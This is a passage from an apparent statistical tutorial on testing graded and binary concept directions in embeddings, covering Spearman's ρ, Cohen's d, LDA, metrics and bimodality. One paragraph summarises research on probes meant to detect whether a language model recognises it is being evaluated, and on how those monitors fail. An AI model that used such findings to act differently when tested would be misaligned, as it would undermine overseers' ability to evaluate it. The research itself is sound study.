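| Medical urgency | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Psychological urgency | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Topic sensitivity | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

On the two urgency axes, the probes did not differ significantly from the two smaller language models, and they ran about 30 times faster than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The probe scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 90 queries to choose the best combination of embedding model and instruction. That choice could change the scores a lot. With Google's model, adding a description of the axis as the instruction raised the medical urgency score from 0.21 to 0.65.

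The pairs seem to have worked for urgency. For medical urgency, changing a query's grade moved its projection 3.7 times as far as paraphrasing it did, and for psychological urgency, 6.2 times as far. Topic explained only 12% and 22% of the variance in the projections, respectively.

For topic sensitivity, topic explained 81%. This axis grades the subject matter itself, so Řeháček and colleagues could not find pairs that shared a topic but differed in grade. For 82% of the grade-2 queries, they instead subtracted the overall grade-0 average, which represented administrative questions. They conclude that the probe learned to separate clinical from administrative text, but they don't rule out a true sensitivity direction.

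Labels from GPT-5.4 would have partly hidden this failure. The topic sensitivity probe scored 0.15 higher with them than with the oncologists' labels, but the scores for urgency changed by no more than 0.04.

The study also offers some evidence about whether the encoding is graded. Since the logs contained only two real queries with suicidal intent, the score of 0.81 for psychological urgency mostly reflects how well the probe separated grade 1 from grade 0. Distress without suicidal intent (grade 1) therefore lies some way along a direction derived only from grades 0 and 2, as a graded encoding predicts. But distress also makes suicidal intent more likely, so graded confidence that a yes-or-no concept applies could produce the same order.

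### What to record about the data

- Who or what assigned the labels, the exact wording of the question, and how far the raters disagreed on each item.
- For labels from a model, its agreement with human labels at each level, and any known overlap between its training text and that of the embeddings.
- The number of items at each level, before and after any merging.
- The cut-off for yes/no labels, or their cross-tabulation with the levels.
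- The rule for merging duplicates.
- The mix of categories at each level.
- For matched pairs, who wrote them, what each pair holds constant, and the share of items that have a true partner.

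## Projecting items onto an ordinal axis

Once the items have levels, the ordinal projection test draws an axis from the lowest level to the highest and measures how well the order of the items along it matches the order of their levels. *Epicure* used this test for tastes, chilli heat, climate and degree of processing.

### The procedure

1. Choose the anchors, the items that define the two ends of the axis. On a scale from 0 to 4, these are usually all the items at level 0 and all the items at level 4. For continuous measurements such as grams of protein, *Epicure* used the lowest and highest thirds of the ingredients.
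2. Subtract the centroid of the low anchors from the centroid of the high ones.
3. Divide the result by its length to get a direction.
4. Project every item onto the direction, including the items at the middle levels.
5. Compute Spearman's ρ between the projections and the levels.

Step 3 doesn't affect ρ, because dividing every projection by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Some researchers also divide each item's embedding by its own length, which turns the projection into a cosine similarity and can change the order. Wartena (2022), in *On the Geometry of Concreteness*, compared the two for English nouns. Cosines correlated with human concreteness ratings at 0.85, and plain projections at 0.74. A researcher should therefore choose between them before seeing the results.

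The table below adds a tomato to the six foods from the first example and gives each food an invented level of sourness. Rice, butter and honey have a centroid of (1, 2), and lemon is the only food at level 4. Subtracting the centroid from lemon's position gives (4, 5), which has a length of √41, or about 6.4, so the direction is about (0.62, 0.78).

| Food | Level | Embedding | Projection | Rank by level | Rank by projection |
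|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Butter | 0 | (0, 3) | 2.3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honey | 0 | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Tomato | 1 | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 4 | 5 |
| Yoghurt | 2 | (3, 4) | 5.0 | 5 | 4 |
| Vinegar | 3 | (4, 7) | 8.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Lemon | 4 | (5, 7) | 8.6 | 7 | 7 |

### Spearman's ρ and tied levels

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy, so the three foods at level 0, which occupy ranks 1 to 3, each get rank 2.

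Both columns of ranks average 4. If we subtract 4 from every rank, multiply the two differences for each food and add the products, we get 25. The squared differences add up to 26 for the levels and 28 for the projections, so ρ = 25 / √(26 × 28), or about 0.93.

Swapping the projections of tomato and yoghurt would put every level in the right order, but ρ would rise only to 0.96. It can't reach 1 because the levels have ties and the projections don't. With n items in total and t items at a given level, the highest possible value is

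ρ_max = √(1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (n³ − n))

where the sum runs over the levels. If a large sample is spread equally over five levels, the ceiling is 0.98 and ties hardly matter. However, the 1,000 foods in the earlier cross-tabulation included 700 at level 0 and five at level 4, which lowers the ceiling to 0.81. A ρ of 0.40 is about half of the maximum for those foods but only about 40% of the maximum for equal levels. Values of ρ for two concepts are therefore hard to compare unless their items are spread over the levels in similar ways.

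### Semantic projection

The anchors don't have to be items from the test. *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential study, used adjectives. To get a size axis in the GloVe word embeddings, the researchers subtracted each of "small", "little" and "tiny" from each of "large", "big" and "huge" and averaged the nine differences. This gives the same axis as subtracting the centroid of the "small" words from the centroid of the "large" words. They then projected animal names onto this axis and compared the results with people's ratings of the animals' size.

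They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, with 25 raters for each. The median Pearson correlation between the projections and the ratings was 0.47, and correlations ranged from −0.15 for cities by cost to 0.94 for first names by gender. The projections put a median of 65% of pairs in the same order as the raters did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both ends of the axis were necessary, since the median correlation fell to 0.06 when Grand and colleagues projected onto the average of the words for one end alone.

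No animal helps to define the size axis, so the scores aren't inflated by testing items on an axis they define. But a few extreme animals, such as whales and mice, could still produce a high correlation even if the order of the others were random. Grand, Blank and colleagues checked this in *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the study, for the 31 combinations with significant results. Removing the ten items with the most extreme ratings lowered the median correlation from 0.62 to 0.50. The raters also agreed less about the remaining items, and this decline was not significantly different from the decline in correlation.

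This is good evidence that the projections carry information about the middle of the scale as well as the ends. It is weaker evidence about any particular feature, because the figures are medians over many features. The researchers also point out that the method works for features that people judge fairly binary, such as whether an animal is wet.

The axis depends heavily on which adjectives are used to build it. In the 2018 version, a line between two opposite adjectives was typically almost 60° away from the average of the other eight lines for the same feature. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, therefore fitted each axis to both the adjectives and some of the human ratings, then tested it on words whose ratings they had held out. With GloVe, adjectives alone put 64% of pairs in the right order, ratings alone 54%,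 and the combination 80%.

The combination helped most where the adjectives had done badly, adding 27 percentage points in the lowest-scoring fifth of category–feature pairs but only 2 points in the highest-scoring fifth. For the formality and complexity of words, where axes from word pairs already worked fairly well, the combination did slightly worse in GloVe.

Axes fitted to ratings alone did badly because they overfit. GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions and most categories had about 50 items, so some direction will match almost any set of ratings. When Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, they still found an axis that fitted perfectly every time. In this setting, a perfect fit on the items used to fit the axis is not evidence that the embeddings encode the feature.

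Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, applied the method to the static token vectors of language models. For each scale, they took the differences between ten pairs of antonyms and scaled them to the same length before averaging, so that each pair counted equally. For 301 words on 28 scales, the correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 in Google's Gemma 3 models. Rescaling the space with a whitening step like the one Park and colleagues use lowered the average correlation by about 20%. The result therefore depends on how length and angle are measured as well as on the anchors. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to activations, averaged over the tokens of four prompts for each word.

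### Other ways to fit an axis

The main methods differ in which items they use and in what they assume about the distances between levels.

| Method | What defines the axis | Assumption about spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme centroids | The averages of the lowest and highest levels | None for the middle levels |
| Single extreme pair | One low item and one high item | None for the middle levels |
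| Ridge regression | All items, with levels as numbers | Equal steps in level match equal steps in projection |
| Ordinal regression | All items, with levels in order | None beyond the order, since it estimates the gaps |

Extreme centroids have an advantage for testing a graded encoding because the items at the middle levels play no part in defining the axis. The order of those levels is therefore a fair test even without held-out items, and a researcher can measure it by computing a second ρ for the middle levels alone.

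Defining the axis by a single extreme pair requires almost no labelling, but the axis then includes every other difference between the two items. An axis from honey to lemon, for example, would run from syrup to fruit as well as from sweet to sour.

Ridge regression looks for weights w and an offset b that minimise

Σ(w · x + b − y)² + λ‖w‖²

where x is an item's embedding and y is its level. The second term penalises large weights, which limits overfitting, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is very large, each item pulls the axis in proportion to how far its level is from the average level. With only two levels, the axis then points in the same direction as the difference between the centroids. With a small λ, the regression has more freedom to use any direction that predicts the levels.

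Squared error penalizes unequal spacing between levels, even when their order is right. If one direction puts all the levels in order but leaves a large gap between 3 and 4, and another spaces them more evenly but puts a few items out of order, ridge regression may choose the second. The middle levels are also used to fit the axis, so their order is a valid test only on held-out items.

Ordinal regression doesn't assume that the steps between levels are equal. A common version fits one direction w and a threshold θ_k for each level boundary, and models the log-odds that an item with embedding x is above level k as w · x − θ_k. The thresholds can be any distance apart, but the direction must be the same at every boundary. If levels 0 and 1 differ along one direction and levels 3 and 4 along another, as happens when the levels lie along a curve, the model will fit poorly. It also needs a penalty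 on the weights in w when the embeddings have many dimensions.

Wartena compared several axes for concreteness using 18,307 English nouns. The axis between the centroids of nouns at the two extremes had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with one from a regression that limits the influence of outliers, but only 0.62 (an angle of about 52°) with one from ordinary least squares. The centroid and least-squares axes still had similar correlations with the ratings, at 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. Both correlations were calculated on the same nouns used to define the axes, which favours least squares in particular. Wartena attributes the different direction of the least-squares axis to extreme values. Another possible cause is that only the outlier-resistant regression had a penalty on its weights. In either case, a high correlation with the ratings does not show that an axis is the only direction for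 the concept.

### Rankability in image embeddings

In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) ran the broadest test of ordinal axes outside language. They call an embedding space rankable for an attribute, such as age, if the images fall in the right order along some axis. The order is rarely perfect in real embeddings, so the researchers fitted an axis by linear regression on training images and computed ρ on separate test images.

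They tested seven encoders, models that turn images into embeddings. ResNet50, ViT-B/32, ConvNeXtV2 and DINOv2 learned from images without captions. The other three were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Nine datasets covered seven attributes: age, crowd size, three head angles, aesthetic quality and the decade of a photograph.

A value of ρ is hard to interpret on its own, so the study compares it with three other scores. The untrained score comes from fitting an axis to the embeddings of an encoder with random weights. The nonlinear score replaces the linear regression with a small neural network, which can use information that doesn't lie along one direction. The fine-tuned score comes from training the encoder itself to predict the attribute. The table gives averages over the seven encoders.

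| Attribute (dataset) | Linear axis | Untrained | Nonlinear | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UTKFace) | 0.766 | 0.199 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| Age (Adience) | 0.861 | 0.266 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-A) | 0.734 | 0.120 | 0.749 | 0.689 |
| Crowd size (ShanghaiTech-B) | 0.869 | 0.135 | 0.887 | 0.840 |
| Head pitch, up or down (BIWI Kinect) | 0.803 | 0.405 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
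| Head yaw, left or right (BIWI Kinect) | 0.434 | 0.078 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head roll, sideways tilt (BIWI Kinect) | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.326 | 0.859 |
| Aesthetics (AVA) | 0.653 | 0.156 | 0.692 | 0.693 |
| Aesthetics (KonIQ-10k) | 0.761 | 0.435 | 0.793 | 0.901 |
| Decade (Historical Color Images) | 0.680 | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.722 |

For age on Adience, which sorts faces into eight age groups, the linear axis scored 0.861. The nonlinear network scored slightly higher, at 0.878, so nearly all the information it recovered about age order lies along one direction. Most of that order comes from training, since the untrained encoders scored 0.266. Untrained encoders scored above 0.4 for pitch and for aesthetics on KonIQ-10k, so zero is the wrong baseline.

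Yaw and roll were the exceptions. Fine-tuned encoders predicted both well, so the images contain the information, but neither a linear axis nor the nonlinear network recovered much of it from the original embeddings. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an attribute is easier to rank if it varies more in the encoder's training data, though they did not test this.

Scores differed widely between encoders, which the averages don't show. DINOv2 scored 0.804 for yaw, while the three versions of CLIP scored between 0.12 and 0.44. CLIP scored higher than DINOv2 for age, aesthetics, decade and pitch.

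The fine-tuned score isn't a strict upper limit. On both ShanghaiTech datasets it was lower than the linear axis's score, and the researchers acknowledge they may not have found the best training settings.

### How few examples recover an axis

An axis often needs much less data than these experiments used. On Adience, about 1,000 of the more than 11,000 labelled images were enough to close 95% of the gap between the untrained score and the score with all the labels. For aesthetics on AVA, 8,000 to 16,000 of about 230,000 images were enough, depending on the version of CLIP.

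Two images can be enough to define a useful axis if they are extreme examples. On Adience, an axis from one of the youngest faces to one of the oldest gave an average ρ of about 0.75, while regression on a similarly small set of labelled faces gave a ρ close to 0. Extreme examples did at least as well as regression up to about 1,000 images, beyond which regression did better.

CLIP places text and images in the same space, so an axis can also be built from text alone, without example images. Sonthalia and colleagues subtracted the embedding of one text description from that of its opposite. The best of 100 such pairs scored 0.782 on Adience, compared with 0.917 for regression on images. For the decade of a photograph, the scores were 0.449 and 0.790.

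An axis from one dataset partly works on another. The Adience age axis scored 0.68 on UTKFace, and the UTKFace axis scored 0.55 on Adience, though the two axes were about 69° apart. This suggests that each regression found a shared age direction along with features specific to its own dataset.

### What ρ does not show

A positive ρ doesn't establish a graded encoding, because a step also produces one. Suppose a binary encoding separates the items above some boundary perfectly from those below it, and the order within each group is random. If p is the share of items above the boundary, the expected ρ in a large sample is

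3p(1 − p) / ρ_max

This is 0.73 with five equally common levels and a boundary between 1 and 2, and 0.42 with the 1,000 unevenly distributed foods and the same boundary. A noisy gradient can score lower than either. For example, if projections rise by one unit per level with a within-level standard deviation of 2.4 units, ρ is only about 0.5 for equally common levels. *Epicure* calls its in-sample ρ of 0.50 for umami a "robust monotonic" gradient, but a step could also produce a value of that size.

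If the labels have almost no ties, ρ_max is close to 1, and the formula gives 0.75 as the highest ρ to expect from a single step. For crowd size on UCF-QNRF, where the counts run from 49 to 12,865, all seven encoders scored at least 0.788 on held-out images, so they are unlikely to encode only whether a crowd is large. However, three separate clusters in the right order could give a ρ of up to 0.89, so these scores don't establish a smooth gradient.

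ρ also ignores spacing. Averages of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the same ρ as averages of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 8 if the items are in the same order. *Epicure* describes ordinal projection as a test for a linear gradient, but ρ can't distinguish equal steps from unequal ones.

ρ also does not show which attribute the axis measures. In the image study, an axis fitted to aesthetic ratings on AVA ordered the crowds in ShanghaiTech-B by size with a ρ of 0.49. Erk and Apidianaki found that sorting words by frequency put 63% of pairs in the right order for formality, almost as many as the 64% from an axis built from word pairs in the language model BERT. A small p-value does not identify the attribute either. With 1,032 ingredients, any ρ above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level, even if it comes entirely from a correlated attribute.

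A ρ near zero also needs careful interpretation, especially when the anchors are among the items tested. The average projection of the high anchors then exceeds that of the low anchors by exactly the distance between their centroids, which was 6.4 in the seven-food example. The way the axis is built therefore puts the two groups of anchors in the right order on average, even if the embeddings contain no information about sourness.

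The correlation ρ can still be near zero if the middle levels are out of order. For example, if levels 0 to 4 are equally common and form tight clusters at 2, 8, 4, 0 and 6, level 4 is above level 0 but ρ is zero. ρ can also be near zero if an extreme level contains very few items. If the five foods at level 4 in the set of 1,000 project above all the others, and the others are in random order, the expected ρ is only 0.02, because five foods barely affect a correlation over 1,000. An axis that depends on so few foods can easily produce this pattern.

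*Epicure* reported in-sample ρ values of −0.02 for sour and 0.03 for bitter. A binary encoding would generally produce higher values. Even if the two groups' averages were only one standard deviation apart, the expected ρ would be about 0.38 for equally common levels and 0.22 for the 1,000 foods. ρ would be close to zero only if nearly all the items were on one side of the boundary, or if the axis were so inaccurate that it missed the difference between the groups. To find out which explanation applies, a researcher needs the number of items and the average projection at each level.

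## Separating two groups by their centroids

Binary centroid separation needs only a yes/no label for each item, whereas the ordinal test needs a level. It draws an axis from the average "no" item to the average "yes" item and measures how far apart the two groups fall on it. *Epicure* used this test for sour, bitter and five textures, and its claim that sour and bitter are "binary rather than graded" rests partly on the results.

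### Measures of separation

As in the original six-food example, a researcher subtracts the "no" centroid from the "yes" centroid, scales the result to length 1 and projects every item onto it. The usual measure for comparing the two groups is Cohen's d, the difference between their average projections divided by their pooled standard deviation s:

d = (m_yes − m_no) / s

s² = [(n_yes − 1)s²_yes + (n_no − 1)s²_no] / (n_yes + n_no − 2)

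Here n is the number of items in a group, and s²_yes and s²_no are the variances of the two groups' projections. For the six foods, the averages are 7.2 and 2.2 and the variances are 3.72 and 0.52. The pooled standard deviation is about 1.46, so d is 5 / 1.46, or about 3.4. As on an ordinal axis, the difference between the averages equals the distance between the centroids, so it can never be negative. This is one reason d is inflated when it is computed from the same items that define the axis.

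The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the projections. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs of one "yes" item and one "no" item in which the "yes" item projects further, with ties counting as half. The six foods form nine pairs, and the sour food projects further in all of them, so U is 9. The p-value is the probability of a U at least this extreme if the labels had nothing to do with the order. With three foods in each group, it can't fall below 0.10, so even perfect separation isn't significant.

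Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the share of "yes" items above a threshold against the share of "no" items above it, for every possible threshold. An AUC of 1 means that every "yes" item projects further than every "no" item, and chance would give 0.5. If yoghurt's projection were 2.6 instead of 5.0, honey would project further than yoghurt, and the AUC would fall to 8/9, or 0.89.

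### How much the groups overlap

If both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d determines the AUC. The difference between a random "yes" item and a random "no" item then has an average of d standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations, because the variances of the two items add up. The probability that the difference is positive is

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The shared area under the two bell curves is 2Φ(−d/2), and a threshold halfway between the averages classifies a share Φ(d/2) of each group correctly.

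| d | AUC | Shared area | Correct with a halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 92% | 54% |
| 0.58 | 0.66 | 77% | 61% |
| 0.84 | 0.72 | 67% | 66% |
| 1.26 | 0.81 | 53% | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% | 93% |

*Epicure* reported a d of 0.84 for sour and 0.91 for bitter. On held-out ingredients, d was 0.58 for both. At 0.58, a randomly chosen sour food projects further than a randomly chosen non-sour food about two times in three. The groups mostly overlap, and about 28% of sour foods fall below the average for non-sour foods.

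The AUC doesn't depend on how common the "yes" items are, but the usefulness of a threshold does. In the earlier cross-tabulation, 80 of the 1,000 foods were sour. With a d of 0.58, a threshold halfway between the two group means would select about 49 of the sour foods and 355 of the other 920, so only 12% of the selected foods would be sour.

Jacob Cohen, after whom the measure is named, suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these benchmarks arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with related ones instead. "Large" is particularly misleading here because the distributions of two groups with a d of 0.8 still share 69% of their area.

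The formula for the AUC is less reliable when the groups have different spreads. Suppose the 920 "no" foods have a standard deviation of 1, the 80 "yes" foods have a standard deviation of 2, and their averages are 1 apart. The pooled standard deviation is close to that of the larger group, so d is 0.90 and the formula gives an AUC of 0.74. The true value is 0.67. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) simulated groups with different spreads and skewed distributions. Cohen's d remained a good estimate of the difference between averages, but the probabilities and overlaps derived from it could be badly biased. Counting pairs is a safer way to compute the AUC because it requires no assumption about the distributions.

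### What a significant difference can reflect

As with ρ, even a small d can be statistically significant. With 80 "yes" foods and 920 "no" foods, a d of about 0.23 is enough for significance at the 5% level on an axis chosen beforehand, even though the two groups' distributions would overlap by 91%.

The difference may also come from something other than the concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually find such a direction by subtracting the average activation for ordinary prompts from the average for prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of framing and put the same tasks in all 36 pairs. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had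 a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A direction can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable across tasks and still depend mostly on the researcher's wording.

The standard test set for these directions compares synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and the two groups differ in many ways besides whether they are tests. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores.

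A useful check is to measure how well superficial features predict the same labels. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicting instructions, did this with a classifier given only a description of each prompt's surface features. The best score from activations was 0.97, which was 17 percentage points above this baseline. That gap is more meaningful than the one between 0.97 and chance. For foods, the equivalent would be predicting sourness from the ingredient's category alone.

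### Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression

The line between the centroids isn't always the direction that separates the groups best. Let δ be the difference between the centroids and Σ the pooled covariance matrix, which records how much the embedding's numbers vary, and vary together, inside the groups. Along any direction w, the separation is

d(w) = w · δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, call this quantity the signal-to-noise ratio. It is largest when w = Σ⁻¹δ, the direction used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA gives less weight to directions in which items vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proves that if the groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no rule, even a nonlinear one, can achieve a higher AUC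 than LDA.

Subtracting centroids is therefore equivalent to LDA when items vary equally and independently in every direction. The two methods also give the same direction if δ lies along one of the principal axes of the variation. Otherwise they give different directions, and the difference can be large when δ lies close to a direction with a lot of unrelated variation.

Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If both groups are normally distributed with equal covariance, its direction approaches the LDA direction as the amount of data grows. The two directions can differ when the groups don't meet these conditions, because items far from the boundary move the centroids and change the covariance matrix but barely affect a logistic regression that already classifies them correctly. As in ridge regression, a strong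 penalty on the weights moves the direction towards the difference between centroids.

The centroid difference has the practical advantage of requiring few estimates. For embeddings with 300 dimensions, Σ contains 45,150 distinct numbers, and with too few items it has no inverse. Researchers then have to add a small amount to its diagonal or otherwise simplify it, and the resulting direction can depend on how they do so.

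*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured the stability of centroid differences and logistic probe weights by splitting the data for a concept into halves and comparing the directions computed from each. For English text in one model, the two halves agreed at 0.86 for centroid differences and 0.52 for probe weights. For Yoruba text in the same model, neither method was stable, with agreements of 0.11 and −0.02. The comparison used a fixed penalty and did not choose the layer to suit the probes, so other settings might narrow the gap.

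### Displacements, readouts and the choice of metric

Yao and colleagues distinguish between a displacement and the weights of a probe, but the centroid test blurs this distinction. The difference between the two centroids is a displacement, and the test also uses it as a readout, projecting each item onto it to get a number.

Suppose an embedding's first number is a length in centimetres and its second is a mass in grams. A displacement of 3 cm and 1 g makes sense, and so does a readout with one coefficient per centimetre and another per gram. But projecting onto the displacement adds square centimetres to square grams, so the result depends on how many grams count as equal to a centimetre.

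A metric, or inner product, gives a rule for converting readouts into displacements. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no general conversion stays consistent under every invertible change of coordinates without a metric. If a matrix A changes the coordinates, a displacement v becomes Av, but a readout w must become A⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of A times w) to keep giving the same numbers. The ordinary dot product is itself a choice of metric, in which one unit counts equally in every direction.

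Suppose each food's embedding has two numbers, and half of the foods are sour. The sour foods (the "yes" group) have their centroid at (3, 1), and the other foods (the "no" group) have theirs at (0, 0). Within each group, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

The centroid axis points along (3, 1), so it mostly follows the first number, which is also the noisier one. Its d is

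(3 × 3 + 1 × 1) / √(3² × 3² + 1² × 0.5²) = 10 / √81.25 ≈ 1.11

LDA divides each component of the displacement by the variance in that dimension, giving weights of 3/9 and 1/0.25, or (1/3, 4). This direction is about 67° from the centroid axis and has a d of √5, or about 2.24.

Dividing the first number by 3 and the second by 0.5 gives both a standard deviation of 1. This is a simple case of whitening, which rescales a space, and rotates it if necessary, so that items vary equally in every direction. The displacement becomes (1, 2), and the line between the centroids now has a d of 2.24 as well.

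| Space | Axis | d | AUC | Projection of food A | Projection of food B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Centroid difference (3, 1) | 1.11 | 0.78 | 2.85 | 0.32 |
| Original | LDA (1/3, 4) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Whitened | Centroid difference (1, 2) | 2.24 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1.79 |

The original embeddings of foods A and B are (3, 0) and (0, 1). A is far ahead of B on the original centroid axis but far behind it after whitening. Whitening preserves the information in every food's embedding, and the same subtraction produced both axes. The choice of metric can therefore change the order of the items as well as the separation between the groups.

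Such rescaling doesn't affect LDA, because Σ changes along with the coordinates. In effect, LDA uses the variation within the groups as its metric. This isn't always the right choice, because whitening also magnifies directions with very little variation, which may contain mostly noise. In Kozlowski and colleagues' study of language models' token vectors, a similar step lowered the agreement with human ratings. Rescaling doesn't affect logistic regression either, unless it penalizes its weights, as most probes do.

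The metric also affects comparisons between axes. Ying and colleagues trained logistic probes on one dataset, tested them on others, and tried to predict each probe's AUC on a new dataset from its cosine similarity to a probe trained on that dataset. For ten datasets about truthfulness, the ordinary cosine explained 44% of the variation in AUC in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the new data explained 98%. For a set of general language tasks, the figures were 6% and 94%. Two probes at a wide ordinary angle can therefore give nearly the same readings if they differ only in directions where the data hardly vary. The study of English and Yoruba used the ordinary cosine, which may partly explain the low agreement it found between logistic probes.

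In some parts of a language model, the ordinary metric is arbitrary. An attention head multiplies query vectors by key vectors, so a programmer could double every query and halve every key without changing the output. Yao and colleagues point out that much more general changes also preserve the output, including some that alter the angles between keys. A centroid axis for keys could therefore order the items differently in two models that behave identically. These changes don't affect the residual stream, where researchers more often look for directions.

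For a binary test, a reasonable precaution is to report d on held-out items for both the centroid axis and a regularised LDA axis. If the two values disagree, a statement such as "sour foods are only weakly separated" applies to one axis, not to the embeddings as a whole.

### Cutting a gradient in two

Even a large and significant d would not show that an encoding is binary. Suppose sourness follows a normal distribution across foods and projection rises with it in a straight line, apart from normal noise. There is no step anywhere. If a labeller answers "yes" for a share p of the foods, starting with the sourest, the separation is

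d = [r h / (p(1 − p))] / √(1 − r²h² / (p(1 − p)))

where r is the correlation between projection and sourness, and h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. The results are as follows.

| Correlation r | d if the sourer half is "yes" | d if the sourest 8% is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.41 |

A noisy gradient with a correlation of 0.35, cut in the middle, gives exactly the 0.58 that *Epicure* found for sour and bitter on held-out ingredients. A perfect gradient gives a d of 2.65 and an AUC of 1, because every food above the cut-off projects further than every food below it. (The usual formula would give 0.97, but cutting a perfect gradient leaves two groups that are far from normal.)

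Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, examined 9,298 patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Age alone distinguished those who died within 30 days from those who survived with an AUC of 0.759, which corresponds to a d of about 1. This is a wider separation than *Epicure* found for sour or bitter, even though age is continuous. Austin and Steyerberg also ran simulations in which the probability of a "yes" rose smoothly with a single normal variable. The formula linking d to the AUC still worked well for AUCs up to about 0.8 or 0.9, so agreement between d and the AUC isn't evidence of two distinct groups either.

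The problem comes from the yes/no labels, which treat a slightly sour food and an extremely sour one as the same. Swapping the embeddings of yoghurt and lemon, for example, would leave d unchanged. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes this loss of information as a reason not to split continuous variables into categories.

### When two groups make two humps

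A binary encoding might appear as two humps in a histogram of all the projections. The histogram has to combine the groups, because plotting each group separately will usually show two humps whether the encoding is binary or graded.

Two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation produce two humps only if d is greater than 2. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof. A normal curve bends downwards, like a dome, within one standard deviation of its average and upwards beyond that. The midpoint between the two averages is d/2 standard deviations from each. If d is less than 2, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a peak there. If d is greater than 2, both bend upwards, and the sum has a valley between two peaks.

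Human height fails this test, although it is the classic textbook example of a distribution with two humps. In the US survey data that Schilling and colleagues used, men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75, so d is about 1.8. The combined curve has a single hump.

Groups of unequal size need to be further apart. With a 30/70 split and equal standard deviations, two humps appear only when d exceeds 2.72. A formula in Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, guarantees a single hump if d is no greater than

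2√(1 + |ln(p / (1 − p))| / 2)

where p is the share of items in one group. For the 80 sour foods among 1,000, this is 2.98.

The seven values of d in *Epicure*'s binary tests ranged from 0.79 for chewiness to 1.26 for hardness, even though they were measured on the ingredients that defined the axes. If the groups are roughly normal with similar spreads, each histogram should have a single hump. That would not rule out a binary encoding, because two groups with different averages can merge into one hump, as men's and women's heights do.

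Two humps would not prove a binary encoding either. A linear gradient produces them if the dataset contains many foods that aren't sour, many very sour ones and few in between. Small samples can also produce them by chance. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a photograph from 1914 in which 175 students stand in rows by height. The rows form two humps even though all the students were men, so a height difference between men and women can't explain them.

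The number of humps depends on the axis too. In the two-dimensional example, the combined projections have one hump on the original centroid axis, where d is 1.11, and two on the LDA axis, where d is 2.24. An axis fitted to few items can match even shuffled labels, so humps on a fitted axis count as evidence only if they also appear in held-out items.

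## What cross-validation adds and what it cannot show

Both d and ρ come out too high when computed on the items that defined the axis. Cross-validation removes this inflation by scoring each axis only on items not used to define it. However, it can't remove the influence of anything the held-out items share with the rest of the dataset, such as a source or context.

### Why an axis fits its own items

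Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues point out in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* that a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can separate 100 data points into two groups as easily as a line can separate two points on a sheet of paper, even if all the data points come from the same distribution. The line between two centroids is less flexible than a fitted boundary, but chance differences between the groups also affect it.

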